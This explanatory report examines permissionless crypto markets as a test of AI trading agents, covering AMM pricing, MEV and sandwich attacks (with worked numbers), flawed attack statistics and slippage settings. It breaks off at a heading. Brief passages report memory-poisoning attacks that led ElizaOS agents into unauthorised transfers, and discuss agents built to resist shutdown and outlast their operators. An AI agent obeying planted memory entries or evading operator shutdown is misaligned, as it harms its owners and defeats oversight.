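# Permissionless crypto markets as a test of autonomous AI trading agents

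## Permissionless markets, AI traders and the idea of coherence

A permissionless market runs as a set of programs on a public blockchain, and anyone with a wallet can use it without approval. The blockchain is a ledger shared by many computers. A wallet is essentially a cryptographic key that controls an account on that ledger. Nobody checks who or what holds the key, so a program can trade on the same terms as a person. Much of the research concerns Ethereum, a network that opened in 2015.

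Simple trading programs have used these markets for years. AI agent wallets, which are accounts from which an AI system can send transactions within any limits its operator sets, are newer. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between software agents, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for a system that runs on one or more large language models, holds assets, deals with outside systems such as exchanges, and plans and executes its own transactions without human approval for each one. This definition excludes bots that follow fixed rules and assistants that wait for a person to confirm. The distinction matters because much of what researchers have measured on blockchains concerns fixed-rule bots and human traders.

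An old argument in decision theory holds that agents who make inconsistent choices will lose money to others until they become consistent or run out of funds. Public blockchain markets look like a natural experiment on this argument, because bots search for careless orders around the clock and settled trades normally can't be reversed.

### One swap, from decision to settlement

When an agent decides to spend 3,000 USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, on ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, the order first exists inside the agent's harness, the software around the model that includes its prompts, memory, tools, limits and order checks. Other traders cannot see the order there, but they may already be able to influence it through the posts, prices and web pages the agent reads. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes attacks in which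 researchers planted false entries in the memory of agents running on ElizaOS, a framework for agents that manage cryptocurrency, and got them to make unauthorised transfers. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) finds the same weakness in the first experiments of 2023, which connected web content directly to the power to sign transactions. Developers have since added checks between the two: keys that work only for certain actions, explicit spending policies, and a simulation of each transaction before the wallet signs it.

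The wallet then signs the message. According to *Transactions*, a page of Ethereum's developer documentation, the signed message includes the sender and recipient, the amount, the highest fee the sender will pay, a counter (the nonce) that numbers the account's transactions, and a data field with instructions for the exchange's program. The signature proves that the holder of the key authorised the message, but not that they understood it. The data field is in hexadecimal, so a person or a model can easily sign something other than what they meant. A newer standard, ERC-7730, lets a wallet translate the field before signing into a plain sentence that gives the amount to be paid and the minimum to be received.

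The agent's software now sends the transaction to one of the network's computers, which passes it on to the rest. The transaction waits in the mempool, the public area where anyone can read submitted transactions before they enter a block. Those who act on it there are mostly searchers, traders (usually bots) that look for profit in pending transactions and bid for a place next to them in the block. Some of these bots copy a pending transaction without analyzing what it does, replace the sender's address with their own, run the copy privately to see whether it makes money, and submit it with a higher fee. Copying an ordinary purchase isn't profitable, but a large purchase raises the price, so a searcher can buy just before it and sell just after, which traders call a sandwich attack.

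The agent can also still send a second transaction with the same nonce and a higher fee, which whoever assembles the block will normally prefer. This is the closest it can get to cancelling the original, and it works only until a block includes that transaction. Ethereum has a slot for a new block every 12 seconds. The agent could also have avoided the mempool by using a service such as Flashbots Protect, which accepts orders privately, according to The Defiant's *What is Maximal Extractable Value (MEV)?*

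A private order is still visible to the block builder that receives it. The builder is a firm or program that assembles transactions into a block, decides their sequence and bids for the block's inclusion. An intermediary called a relay checks the finished block and passes on only a header and the bid. The validator whose turn it is to propose a block picks the highest bid and signs the header before seeing the contents, so it usually knows the least about the trade despite having the formal power to include it. CVJ.CH's *Ethereum Glamsterdam Upgrade* (2026) reported that over 88% of Ethereum blocks were produced this way in mid-2026, through software outside the protocol called MEV-Boost. Developers want to write the split between builder and proposer into Ethereum's own rules. The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported in late November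 that the change was running on one test network, with a second to follow and no date for the main network.

When a block includes the swap, it executes against the exchange in whatever state the earlier transactions in that block have left it, so the agent may not get the price it saw when it decided. The result can also still be reversed for a time. Ben Edgington, who coordinates the work on making Ethereum settle faster, explains that validators vote in rounds of 32 slots and need two rounds to finalise a block. That takes at least 768 seconds, and 960 on average for a given transaction. In normal conditions, the latest 63 to 95 blocks could therefore be reversed in principle. Accidental reversals are short, and the transactions usually go back to the mempool and into a later block. After finality, attackers who wanted a conflicting history would forfeit at least a third of all the ether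 that validators have staked (almost 13 million ETH when Edgington wrote). The only other way to reverse a finalised block is for the people who run the network to agree to rewrite its history.

### How the exchange sets its price

What a stranger can gain from the agent's order depends on how the exchange prices it. Many exchanges on Ethereum are automated market makers (AMMs), programs that hold two or more tokens and quote prices by a formula. Liquidity providers deposit the tokens and earn a share of the fees. In the design that Uniswap describes in its documentation, a pool holds *x* of one token and *y* of another, and a trade must leave their product unchanged:

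*x* × *y* = *k*

A trader who pays in an amount Δ*x* receives whatever amount Δ*y* keeps the product at *k*. *Uniswap and Constant Product Market Makers (CPMM)*, a set of notes on an Ethereum site, derives it in one line from (*x* + Δ*x*)(*y* − Δ*y*) = *xy*:

Δ*y* = *y* × Δ*x* / (*x* + Δ*x*)

Suppose the pool holds 300,000 USDC and 100 ETH, so that one ETH starts at 3,000 USDC and *k* is 30 million. The agent pays in 3,000 USDC and receives 100 × 3,000 / 303,000, or about 0.9901 ETH, at an average price of 3,030 USDC per ETH, 1% above the starting price. Uniswap's 0.30% fee, which stays in the pool, would lower the amount to about 0.9872 ETH. Without the fee, the average price exceeds the starting price by exactly Δ*x*/*x*, so an order ten times as large would pay 10% above it. This increase is linear, although Uniswap describes the rate for larger trades as "exponentially worse".

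The swap also moves the pool's price away from the market price. The pool now holds 303,000 USDC and 99.0099 ETH, which implies a price of about 3,060, while ETH still costs 3,000 elsewhere. An arbitrageur can buy 0.9901 ETH elsewhere for 2,970.30 USDC, sell it to the pool for 3,000, and keep 29.70 (again ignoring fees), which is the amount the agent overpaid. The agent's price impact therefore funds the kind of trade Uniswap relies on to pull its prices back toward the market's.

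### Maximal extractable value

Trading immediately after the agent is worth 29.70 USDC, and whoever orders the transactions in the block controls who can do it. Maximal extractable value (MEV) is the profit available from choosing, adding or ordering the transactions in a block, beyond the standard block reward and fees. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term as "miner extractable value" because miners chose the order at the time. Ethereum replaced its miners with validators in 2022, and the M now stands for "maximal".

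Daian and colleagues studied bots on Ethereum's decentralised exchanges, limiting their analysis to the cleanest cases, which they called pure revenue opportunities. In these, a bot makes several trades inside one transaction and ends with a net gain in every token it trades. This is possible because a blockchain transaction executes either in full or not at all. On an ordinary exchange, an arbitrageur may complete the purchase and then miss the sale, but here the program cancels the purchase if the sale fails. The researchers estimated that these trades had brought in more than $6 million in revenue by the time of writing, and they gave this figure as a lower bound.

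In one of their examples, from 15 November 2018, a user of the exchange TokenStore had offered to buy an obscure token, Free Coin, at ten times the market rate, apparently through a slip in using the exchange's software. A bot bought the token from another order and sold it into the overpriced one in a single transaction. Bots competed hard for such trades by raising the fees they offered. In one auction that the researchers recorded, a bot topped its rival's new bid within about 55 milliseconds.

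In the most crowded kinds of arbitrage, a searcher may pay 90% or more of the revenue to the validator in fees, according to *Maximal extractable value (MEV)*, from Ethereum's documentation. The same page describes some of this activity as useful, since arbitrage corrects prices and searchers also close out loans whose collateral has fallen too far. Daian and colleagues were more worried about the ledger itself, because miners have a reason to rewrite recent history if reordering past trades earns more than adding new blocks.

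### What a trader can do about a mistake

In the steps above, no one is responsible for undoing a trade when the trader makes an error. With a card payment, the cardholder can dispute a charge with the bank that issued the card, and under the card networks' rules the bank can take the money back from the merchant. This is called a chargeback, and it covers things like fraud, a wrong amount or goods that never arrive, but not a poor bargain.

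A brokerage order falls in between. American stock exchanges can cancel trades at prices far out of line with the market, and the customer can complain to a named, regulated firm. But customers have less protection than many probably assume. Finder, a site that compares financial products, read the 2026 disclosures of five platforms that let AI agents trade for retail customers (Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull) and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. The American insurance scheme for brokerage accounts covers up to $500,000 when a broker fails and assets go missing, but it doesn't cover the loss when an agent buys a share that then falls. When an agent loses money through bad judgement, its owner is therefore hardly better off at Robinhood than on Ethereum.

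AI trading agents can make outright errors. In February 2026, an OpenAI employee set up a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde with $50,000 and instructions to "make no mistakes". Days later, the bot tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency. According to Finder, it sent everything it held, which the bot itself reported as about a quarter of a million dollars. There was no bank involved that could reverse the transfer.

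Fraud and theft are still crimes on a blockchain, a court can order repayment, and a person who receives money by mistake may well owe it back. But no remedy is automatic. The injured party has to find the recipient, who may have opened the account without giving a name, and then persuade or compel that person to send the money back in a new transaction. Some token issuers freeze funds and some projects repay their users, but a trader cannot count on either.

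### Automation and autonomy

Companies that sell wallets for AI agents often claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since it can then earn, spend and survive on its own. Allen and colleagues list this among the field's misconceptions and distinguish two kinds of autonomy. Intelligence autonomy is the ability to act on one's own perception and learning instead of a fixed program. Execution autonomy is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown, which is what blockchain developers usually mean when they call a program autonomous. Current AI agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but not necessarily execution autonomy, because an administrator can switch off the server.

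A wallet makes a model neither more intelligent nor harder to shut down. It lets the model trade and pay without a person approving each step. This automation does not strictly need a blockchain, as the five retail platforms show.

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), by contrast, notes that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level, and treats such wallets as necessary for an agent that could pay for its own computing and outlast its operator. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because an agent with a wallet still needs a machine to run on and access to a model, and Allen and colleagues also name unstoppable agents as a danger worth studying. For the agents now trading, though, it is sensible to assume that each wallet has a human operator who can refill it, reprogram the agent or shut the agent down. Researchers studying whether losses change an agent's behaviour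 therefore need to establish whether the agent or its operator made the change.

### Coherence and the claim under test

An agent is coherent if its preferences and probabilities are consistent in the way expected-utility theory requires. For example, if it prefers a certain amount of ETH to a certain amount of bitcoin, and that bitcoin to a certain number of dollars, it must also prefer the ETH to the dollars. A coherent agent can still have unwise preferences, such as always preferring a worthless token to everything else.

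A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences through a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together are certain to leave it worse off. Suppose an agent holds token A and prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each strongly enough to pay a dollar for the exchange. A trader can swap the agent's A for B, then B for C, then C for A, charging a dollar each time. The agent again holds token A but has three dollars less, and nothing in its preferences stops it from repeating the trades.

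The counterpart for probabilities is the Dutch book, a set of bets at the agent's own stated odds that loses it money whatever happens. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that ETH will close above $3,000 on Friday and a 60% chance that it will not. By those odds, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if ETH closes above $3,000, and also for a ticket that pays a dollar if it does not. The agent buys both for $1.20, but exactly one pays, so it loses 20 cents.

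The claim under test is that exploitation of this kind pushes agents toward coherence through selection. Inconsistent agents will accept trades that add up to a sure loss, and if enough others are looking for a profit, somebody will offer those trades. The agent or its owner then either fixes the inconsistency or keeps losing money until none is left. Over time, most of the traders still in the market should be consistent. Writers on AI safety have used this argument to predict that advanced AI systems will come to behave as if they maximised expected utility, whatever their designers intended.

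Permissionless markets seem close to an ideal setting for testing this claim. Anyone can enter, many orders are visible in advance, some arbitrage carries almost no risk once it executes, and no bank refunds losses. If the claim holds in these markets, trading records should show that, among agents that trade similar amounts at similar speeds, those with less consistent preferences or probabilities lose more. The records should also show that agents with such losses either correct the inconsistency, so that the same exploit stops working on them, or leave the market.

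Both predictions need careful checking. The 2018 Free Coin order lost money for the trader who placed it, but entering a price incorrectly isn't evidence of inconsistent preferences. Corrections to AI agents are just as easy to misread. If an operator adds a spending limit or a price check to the harness, the losses may stop and the wallet's trades may look more coherent, even though the model still has circular preferences among A, B and C.

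## How sandwich attacks take money from a swap

A trader can lose money to a sandwich attack without mistyping a price or having inconsistent preferences. The attacker only has to see or guess a pending order and know roughly the worst price the trader will accept. Traders usually state this limit in the order as a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall from the quoted amount that they will accept. If the shortfall would be larger, the exchange's program cancels the trade.

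### One attack, worked through

Suppose a constant-product pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so that one ETH starts at 2,000 USDC. The victim offers 20,000 USDC. Ignoring fees, the pool quotes 9.901 ETH, and with a tolerance of 1% the victim will accept anything down to 9.802 ETH. If an attacker buys first with *a* USDC, the victim receives this many ETH:

2,000,000,000 × 20,000 / [(2,000,000 + *a*) × (2,020,000 + *a*)]

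Setting this equal to 9.802 gives *a* ≈ 10,126. If the attacker bought more, the victim's swap would breach its limit and be cancelled, and the attacker would be left holding ETH with nobody to push the price up further.

| Trade | Pays | Receives | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker buys | 10,126 USDC | 5.037 ETH | 994.963 ETH, 2,010,126 USDC |
| Victim buys | 20,000 USDC | 9.802 ETH | 985.161 ETH, 2,030,126 USDC |
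| Attacker sells | 5.037 ETH | 10,328 USDC | 990.198 ETH, 2,019,798 USDC |

The attacker gains 202 USDC, about 1% of the victim's order. The victim receives 0.099 ETH less, worth 198 USDC at the starting price, which is the full loss that their slippage tolerance allowed.

### When the attack stops paying

A 0.3% pool fee applies to both of the attacker's trades and cuts the attacker's gain from 202 USDC to 140 USDC. The fee also lowers the victim's quote to 9.872 ETH and the limit to 9.773 ETH, and slightly raises the largest possible first purchase, to 10,141 USDC.

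The fee also protects small orders completely. An order moves the pool's price by about twice its share of the pool, and the attacker pays the fee twice, so an attack is profitable only if the order exceeds about 0.3% of the pool's USDC, or roughly 6,000 USDC in this pool. An attack that used up the full 1% tolerance on a 5,000 USDC order would lose about 10 USDC.

Gas, the network's charge for executing a transaction, is now a minor cost on Ethereum. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* (2026), an analysis on the Flashbots forum, gives $1.22 for the two trades of an attack on 11 March 2026. The payment to the block builder is far larger. Any bot that sees the order in the public mempool can attempt the same attack, and each can afford to bid up to 139 USDC for the position. Cointelegraph Research, using figures from the analytics firm EigenPhi, put attackers' margins on Ethereum at about 5% for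 the year to October 2025. At that margin the example looks like this:

| Attacker's gain | USDC |
|---|---|
| With no costs | 202 |
| After the 0.3% pool fee on both trades | 140 |
| After gas | 139 |
| After a builder payment that leaves a 5% margin | 7 |

The attacker therefore keeps very little of what the victim loses. About 61 USDC goes to the pool's liquidity providers and about 132 USDC goes to the builder, which has to bid most of it to get the validator to choose its block over other builders' blocks.

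The size of that payment depends on how many bots can see the order. *No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues, 2026) examines blocks that Ethereum discarded between January 2024 and June 2026 after a validator had broadcast them, which exposed any private transactions inside. Some of these transactions later also appeared in the public mempool, and when bots attacked them, fees took 76% of the gross profit and the median attack netted one cent. When bots could see the transaction only in the discarded block, fees took 11% and the median attack netted $37.

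### What Ethereum traders lose

According to Cointelegraph Research, sandwich attacks cost traders on Ethereum about $60 million between November 2024 and October 2025, and one bot carried out about 70% of the attacks. The amount taken each month fell from nearly $10 million to about $2.5 million over that period. Much of the fall is probably because attackers could see fewer orders. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public mempool's share of swaps fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026.

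Nearly 40% of the attacks took place in low-volatility pools, where the two tokens keep almost the same relative price. These pools often charge lower fees, which make smaller orders worth attacking. With a fee of 0.05%, the smallest such order in the example's pool would be about 1,000 USDC instead of 6,000. A large order can lose most of its value even when both tokens track the dollar. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes a trader who offered 220,000 USDC for USDT on Uniswap in March 2025 and received about 5,000 USDT after a sandwich attack.

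Estimates of the number of attacks differ by a factor of about ten. Press accounts give both 95,000 for the year and 60,000 to 90,000 a month, or 720,000 to 1.08 million a year. The monthly range is much closer to the other evidence. *Sandwiched and Silent* (Mancino and Rezzoli, 2025) confirmed 117,581 attacks on publicly sent transactions in November and December 2024. That is about 59,000 a month, and the two-month count exceeds the supposed total for the year. EigenPhi figures quoted in *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* show $4.749 million in total profit over the 30 days to mid-March 2026, at an average of $76 per attack, which implies about 62,000 attacks.

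The average loss also casts doubt on the figure of 95,000 attacks. If 95,000 attacks had caused losses of $60 million, the average victim would have lost over $600, but the monthly range implies an average of $56 to $83. The figure may be a mislabelled monthly count, or it may cover a narrower class of attacks.

Counts of sandwich attacks depend on how researchers define an attacker. Heimbach and colleagues found 1,786,785 public attacks on Ethereum from July 2023 to June 2026, just under 50,000 a month. To avoid counting bots that just trade often in both directions, they included a bot only if sandwich trades made up at least 25% of its swaps. With a 33% threshold, the total falls to 0.76 million, mostly because this excludes one bot whose 985,291 attacks made up 29.3% of its swaps. The total rises to 2.74 million with a 10% threshold.

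### How a $113 loss became a $2.36 million profit

Dollar figures are less reliable than counts, because someone has to put a price on whatever tokens the attacker has left. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy* examines an attack of 10 March 2026 for which EigenPhi's site displayed a profit of $2.36 million. One of the two victims paid 625 USDC for ether and lost about $13. The other spent about $100 on an obscure token with no reliable price, so the analysis counts the full $100 as lost. Together, the victims lost about $113 at most.

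The rest came from a pricing error. The bot finished with 0.000473 COW, a token from a little-known project named cowfarm finance. In its last trade it had received half a dollar for about a ten-billionth of a COW, which implies a price of almost $5 billion per token. EigenPhi's software applied this price to the COW the bot still held. The analyst got a quote from Uniswap of less than one cent for that amount.

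Two similar errors occurred in the same month. In one, a token's contract took 90% of every trade as a fee, but the software credited the bot with tokens it had not kept. It therefore displayed a profit of $1.79 million on an attack whose victim had spent $1.44. In the other, the software missed most of the bot's final sale and counted its $544,000 first purchase as profit. The bot had actually made 19 cents and some tokens that it could hardly sell.

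These three attacks made up about 99% of the sandwich profit EigenPhi reported for the 30 days. Correcting their figures lowers the average profit per attack from $76 to under $1, the average loss per victim from $98 to $22, and the attackers' margin from about 77% to about 3%, close to the 5% that Cointelegraph Research reported. But the $60 million estimate for the year also comes from EigenPhi, and one uncaught error of $2.36 million would account for nearly all the extraction in a month like October 2025.

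Detection methods can also miss sandwich attacks, and these errors are harder to notice than false positives. According to a Flashbots research brief, the prominent sandwich bot jaredfromsubway.eth seems to have become harder to detect after moving to a new contract, because it now more often uses other people's trades to help move prices.

### Why rollups mute the classic attack

Many AI agents trade on Base, Solana or Hyperliquid, where their exposure to sandwich attacks differs from that on Ethereum's main network. Base is a rollup, a network that executes transactions outside Ethereum and periodically records the results on it. A single operator, the sequencer, orders Base's transactions and keeps pending ones private. Arbitrum and Optimism work similarly.

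On Ethereum, an attacker can bid for a bundle that fixes the order of all three trades and goes into the block whole or not at all. Base has no such market, so the attacker has to guess when the victim will trade, submit the two attacking trades separately, and hope the victim's trade lands between them. In the worked example, buying and selling without the victim's trade in between would lose about 60 USDC in pool fees. A successful attack would gain 140 USDC, so the attacker needs to succeed about 30% of the time to break even. Gogol and colleagues estimate the chance of correct placement on rollups at 5% to 20%. Even at 20%, an attack that looks lucrative on Ethereum would lose about 20 USDC on average. Their estimate comes from a model with typical delays and batch times, not from observed attempts, so it is only a rough guide.

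Arbitrage bots that can't see pending transactions send probes to look for profitable trades. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (Solmaz, Heimbach and colleagues, 2025) found that contracts searching for arbitrage used 51% of all gas on Base in the first quarter of 2025. Only 6.3% of these contracts' transactions that touched an exchange on Base made a trade, compared with 95.8% on Ethereum. A probe can check prices and trade within one transaction, or stop at little cost if there is no profit. A sandwich attack can't be tried as cheaply because it needs two transactions with someone else's in between.

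Searching for trading patterns can easily overcount sandwich attacks. Gogol and colleagues found 50,952 cases on Base between January and September 2025 in which one party traded before and after another within the same block. They concluded that about 95% of such patterns across five rollups were false positives. In a real attack, the bot should sell about as much as it bought, but the two amounts were within 10% of each other in only 14.3% of the Base cases. The median flagged address on Base also made over 6,000 transactions a day but produced only 14 suspicious patterns in nine months.

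Another of their checks is weaker. They expect the attacker's first purchase to be about half the victim's order, which holds in the worked example only because the order and the tolerance both happen to be 1%. With a tolerance of 2%, the attacker would buy with about 20,400 USDC, more than the victim's entire order, and earn twice as much. Before fees, a larger first purchase always earns more, up to the size the victim's limit allows. Gogol and colleagues use the same approximation to estimate profits, so their median result for Base, a loss of $2.23 per pattern, is probably too pessimistic.

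Gogol and colleagues' conclusion still holds up, because Heimbach and colleagues reached a similar one by a different method. Heimbach and colleagues counted only bots with at least 100 attacks, most of them profitable. They found 1,889 attacks on Base in the three years to June 2026, with a combined gross profit of $3,031. In the months that Gogol and colleagues studied, they found only one bot, with 239 attacks. Those attacks all spanned more than one block, so they fell outside Gogol and colleagues' search.

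That bot apparently did not need to see its victims' orders. Three wallets were running a scripted loop, each time selling a similar amount of ether for a different token, roughly every two minutes and more than 230 times. The bot bought shortly before each expected trade and sold shortly after. In one cycle it spent 0.000688 ETH and got back 0.000726, a gain of a few cents, and only 51% of its attempts made money. An AI agent that trades similar amounts on a fixed schedule could be predicted in the same way, even on a network with no public mempool.

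A second gap opens when a trader sends an order to a rollup from Ethereum, because the message is public there before it reaches the sequencer. *SoK: The Evolution of Maximal Extractable Value*, a 2026 survey, reports that this delay averages 798 seconds on Arbitrum and 83 seconds on Optimism. It also describes how researchers showed on test networks that attackers could exploit these delays.

### Solana and other networks

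Solana has no public mempool either, but sandwich attacks are far more common there. Software on Solana forwards each transaction to the validators due to produce the next blocks, who are called leaders. More parties therefore handle an order before it executes than on a rollup with one sequencer. Heimbach and colleagues compared several networks over the three years to June 2026:

| Network | Who normally sees a waiting order | Attacks | Bots |
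|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, public orders only | Anyone | 1.79 million | 195 |
| Solana | Upcoming leaders | 28.0 million | 8,631 |
| Tron | Anyone, but validators order by arrival time | 38,567 | 12 |
| Base | The sequencer | 1,889 | 4 |
| Arbitrum | The sequencer | 0 | 0 |

The sandwich bots on Solana made $383 million before fees, and fees took only 10% of it. Solana Compass' *Scale or Die at Accelerate 2025*, a summary of a conference talk, similarly puts sandwich bots' tips to validators at 15–20% of profits, compared with 50–60% for arbitrage bots. Attackers probably don't have to bid as much as on Ethereum because fewer rivals see each victim's order.

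The source of the leaks has changed. Until March 2024, the infrastructure company Jito ran a service that held transactions for up to 200 milliseconds and let searchers read them. Attacks exceeded 100,000 a day shortly before the service closed. They continued after that, and some validators' blocks contained far more than their share. The Solana Foundation and two large staking pools responded by withdrawing support from validators they held responsible. Since October 2025, few attacks have clustered around particular validators, and 96% have spanned more than one block. The victims are now concentrated among users of a few trading applications. One of them, Axiom, has accounted for over 37% of victims since the second quarter of 2025, at least 13 times its share of swaps. Axiom may be leaking orders, or its users may trade more in thin markets, where attacks are more profitable.

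In Blockworks' *Solana sandwich attacks 'way down'*, Max Resnick, an economist at the Solana developer Anza, said that the rate of attacks was "way down". Data from Heimbach and colleagues also show a decline, with the daily average falling from about 41,000 attacks in the period up to January 2025 to about 26,000 during 2025, and to about 20,700 after October. As on Ethereum, these counts depend on the required share of sandwich trades. Lowering that threshold from 60% to 10% raises the three-year total for Solana from 15.6 million to 34.9 million.

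A lack of attacks doesn't prove that a network is safe. Arbitrum's design resembles Base's, yet persistent attackers have appeared only on Base. The twelve bots on Tron profited on 74% to 96% of their attacks, probably by getting their orders to the block producer faster than the victim's, although Tron's founder claimed that ordering by arrival time blocked about 98% of front-running.

Neither Heimbach and colleagues nor Gogol and colleagues measured Hyperliquid. Its main exchange matches buyers and sellers through an order book instead of setting prices with a pool formula, so the calculation in the worked example would not apply there. A bot that learns of a large order in advance could still buy ahead of it.

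## Slippage settings and what they cost

In the sandwich attack example, the victim lost exactly as much as their slippage tolerance allowed. A tighter setting would have limited the loss but made the trade more likely to fail, since prices move between quote and execution even when nobody attacks. A failed trade still costs gas, and the trader has to try again at a new price.

### Price impact and slippage

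The tolerance limits only the shortfall from the quote. The quote already includes price impact, the amount by which an order worsens its own price. In the worked attack, the 20,000 USDC order would have bought 10 ETH at the starting price, but price impact reduced the quote by 0.099 ETH to 9.901 ETH. The victim then lost another 0.099 ETH to the attacker as slippage.

An order of 2,000,000 USDC, as much as the same pool already held, would receive 500 ETH, half of what it would buy at the starting price. No attacker is involved, and even a tolerance of 0.1% would let the trade through, because tolerance is measured against the quote, which was also 500 ETH. The distinction between the quote and the starting price also matters for a very large swap in March 2026, which the section on solvers covers.

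Developers sometimes confuse slippage with price impact. In November 2026, Coinbase's documentation for its swap service defined the slippage tolerance as the "maximum acceptable price impact", then explained that a trade reverts if the price moves too far between quote and execution, which is slippage. A model that relies on the definition could easily conclude that a 1% setting blocks orders that are too large for the pool.

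Adams, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Let MEV Slip*, measured both costs in 534,198 swaps made through Uniswap's interface on Ethereum between January and August 2023. One of the two pools traded ether against USDC, and the other traded it against PEPE, a volatile memecoin. Average costs as a share of the amount traded were:

| Swaps | Gas | Slippage | Pool fee | Price impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
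| USDC, all | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.22% |
| USDC, over $100,000 | 0.006% | 0.11% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.24% |
| PEPE, all | 0.66% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 0.34% | 1.40% |
| PEPE, over $100,000 | 0.04% | 0.14% | 0.30% | 1.64% | 2.12% |

In the large PEPE swaps, price impact cost more than ten times as much as slippage. A trader can reduce price impact by splitting the order or finding a deeper pool, but not by changing the slippage tolerance. Attackers caused only part of the slippage. Adams and colleagues classified slippage as adversarial if it came from a private transaction placed just before the swap, and as "collision" slippage if it came from ordinary trades. In the USDC pool, each extra $1 million of order size was associated with another 0.14 percentage points of slippage, about 0.12 of which was adversarial.

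### The expected cost of a setting

A simple estimate of what a tolerance costs is:

expected cost = (chance of failure × cost of retrying) + (chance of attack × amount exposed)

The table uses the same 20,000 USDC order and assumes that a retry costs 40 USDC, mostly because the price moves while the trader waits. It also assumes that with a tolerance of 0.1% the trade fails 5% of the time, with 0.5% it fails 0.2% of the time, and with 3% it never fails. The chance of attack is harder to guess, so the table uses two values, 50% for an order that many bots can see and 1% for an order that few can see.

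| Tolerance | Expected cost of failure | Amount exposed | Total at 50% chance of attack | Total at 1% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.00 USDC | 20 USDC | 12.00 USDC | 2.20 USDC |
| 0.5% | 0.08 USDC | 100 USDC | 50.08 USDC | 1.08 USDC |
| 3% | 0 USDC | 600 USDC | 300.00 USDC | 6.00 USDC |

The tightest slippage setting is best when attacks are likely, and the middle one is best when they're rare. They cost the same when the chance of attack is 2.4%.

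A looser setting can make sense for a volatile token. Suppose trades in a new token fail 40% of the time with a 0.5% slippage setting and 3% of the time with a 3% setting, and each failure costs 400 USDC because the price moves quickly. The 3% setting is then cheaper unless the chance of attack exceeds about 30%.

That chance depends on the order's size relative to the pool, the network and the route. *Quantifying Sub-Optimality in Routing for Automated Market Makers* (2026) found that the dollar volume of sandwiched swaps was concentrated in three routers (Universal, 1inch v4 and Odos v2) and was negligible on CoWSwap, which settles orders in batches. Private orders still carry some risk. Heimbach and colleagues estimated the gross profit from attacking one on Ethereum at around $10.

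The amount exposed is an upper limit on the loss. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) shows that the attacker's first purchase has a most profitable size, because pool fees eventually outweigh the gain, and that loosening the tolerance beyond what a purchase of that size requires does not increase the loss. In the example's pool, though, that size is about 4.7 million USDC, and the victim's trade would still execute after such a purchase only with a tolerance of about 91%. At ordinary settings, an attacker with enough capital will therefore take everything the tolerance allows.

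### Setting the tolerance by trade size

Heimbach and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Eliminating Sandwich Attacks with the Help of Game Theory*, proposed a rule for choosing the tolerance. An attacker has to pay for two trades and can't gain more than the victim loses. The attack therefore cannot pay as long as

tolerance × order size < 2 × network fee for one swap

With the assumed $4 fee, the limit is 8% for a $100 order, 0.8% for $1,000, 0.08% for $10,000 and 0.008% for $100,000, so a fixed setting of 0.5% is needlessly tight for small orders and too loose for large ones.

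The rule then checks whether such a tight setting would cost too much in failed trades. If *p* is the chance of failure, the expected cost of retrying, including repeated failures, is

*p* / (1 − *p*) × (0.375 × network fee + average price change after a failure)

The 0.375 is the sum of 0.25, because a failed swap uses a quarter of the normal gas, and 0.125, because the base fee can rise by 12.5% in the next block. The trader estimates the other terms from about the last 2,000 blocks of the pool's history. If retries are cheap enough, the trader sets the tolerance just below the attack limit. Otherwise, the trader sets it where retrying costs as much as an attack would, and accepts the risk of being attacked.

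This probably overstates the cost of a tight setting, because it counts the whole price change as a cost of failure, even though a trader with a looser tolerance would also have paid the worse price.

Heimbach and Wattenhofer tested the rule by simulating a trade in each of 120,000 Ethereum blocks from January 2021. In the busiest pool they studied, ether-USDC, $10,000 orders failed 6,814 times under the rule and 253 times at the fixed 0.5% that Uniswap then suggested. (The failure rates assumed above are close to those in this pool.) The rule still cost less on average, at $1.44 per order compared with $51 for the fixed setting.

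But the simulation assumes that bots attack every order above the limit, and it leaves out the pool fee the attacker pays. With a 0.3% fee, a $10,000 order is worth attacking only if the pool holds less than about $3.3 million of the token the trader pays in. In deeper pools, the fixed setting would have cost far less than $51.

Gas has also become much cheaper. An attack's two trades cost $1.22 on Ethereum in March 2026, so a 0.5% tolerance now passes the test only for orders below $244, compared with $1,600 at the 2022 paper's fee. To pass, a $10,000 order now needs a tolerance below about 0.012%. More than 10% of trades in the busiest pool of January 2021 would have failed at that setting. A tight tolerance still limits the loss, but for most orders it can no longer make an attack unprofitable by itself.

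### How much loose settings have cost

Traders in the USDC pool that Adams and colleagues studied mostly kept the default slippage tolerance of 0.5%, which was both the median and the 25th percentile. In the PEPE pool, the median was 3% and the 25th percentile was 1%, because either traders or the interface raised the setting. The difference in failure rates probably explains the higher tolerances. Fewer than 0.5% of the USDC swaps failed, while nearly 10% of the PEPE swaps failed when the token launched in April 2023 and about 3% in August.

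For PEPE, a 3% tolerance was associated with about 0.03 percentage points more slippage than a 0.5% tolerance, or roughly 80 cents on the average swap of $2,681. Less than half of the extra slippage was adversarial. That part matches what one would expect if about one swap in 200 lost all 2.5 percentage points of extra tolerance.

This is much less than the maximum, but it is weak evidence about the risk to a large order, because half of the PEPE swaps were below $407 and many were probably too small to attack. Adams and colleagues controlled for volatility and order size, but traders who raise their tolerance may still differ in other ways from those who don't.

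### Defaults in 2026

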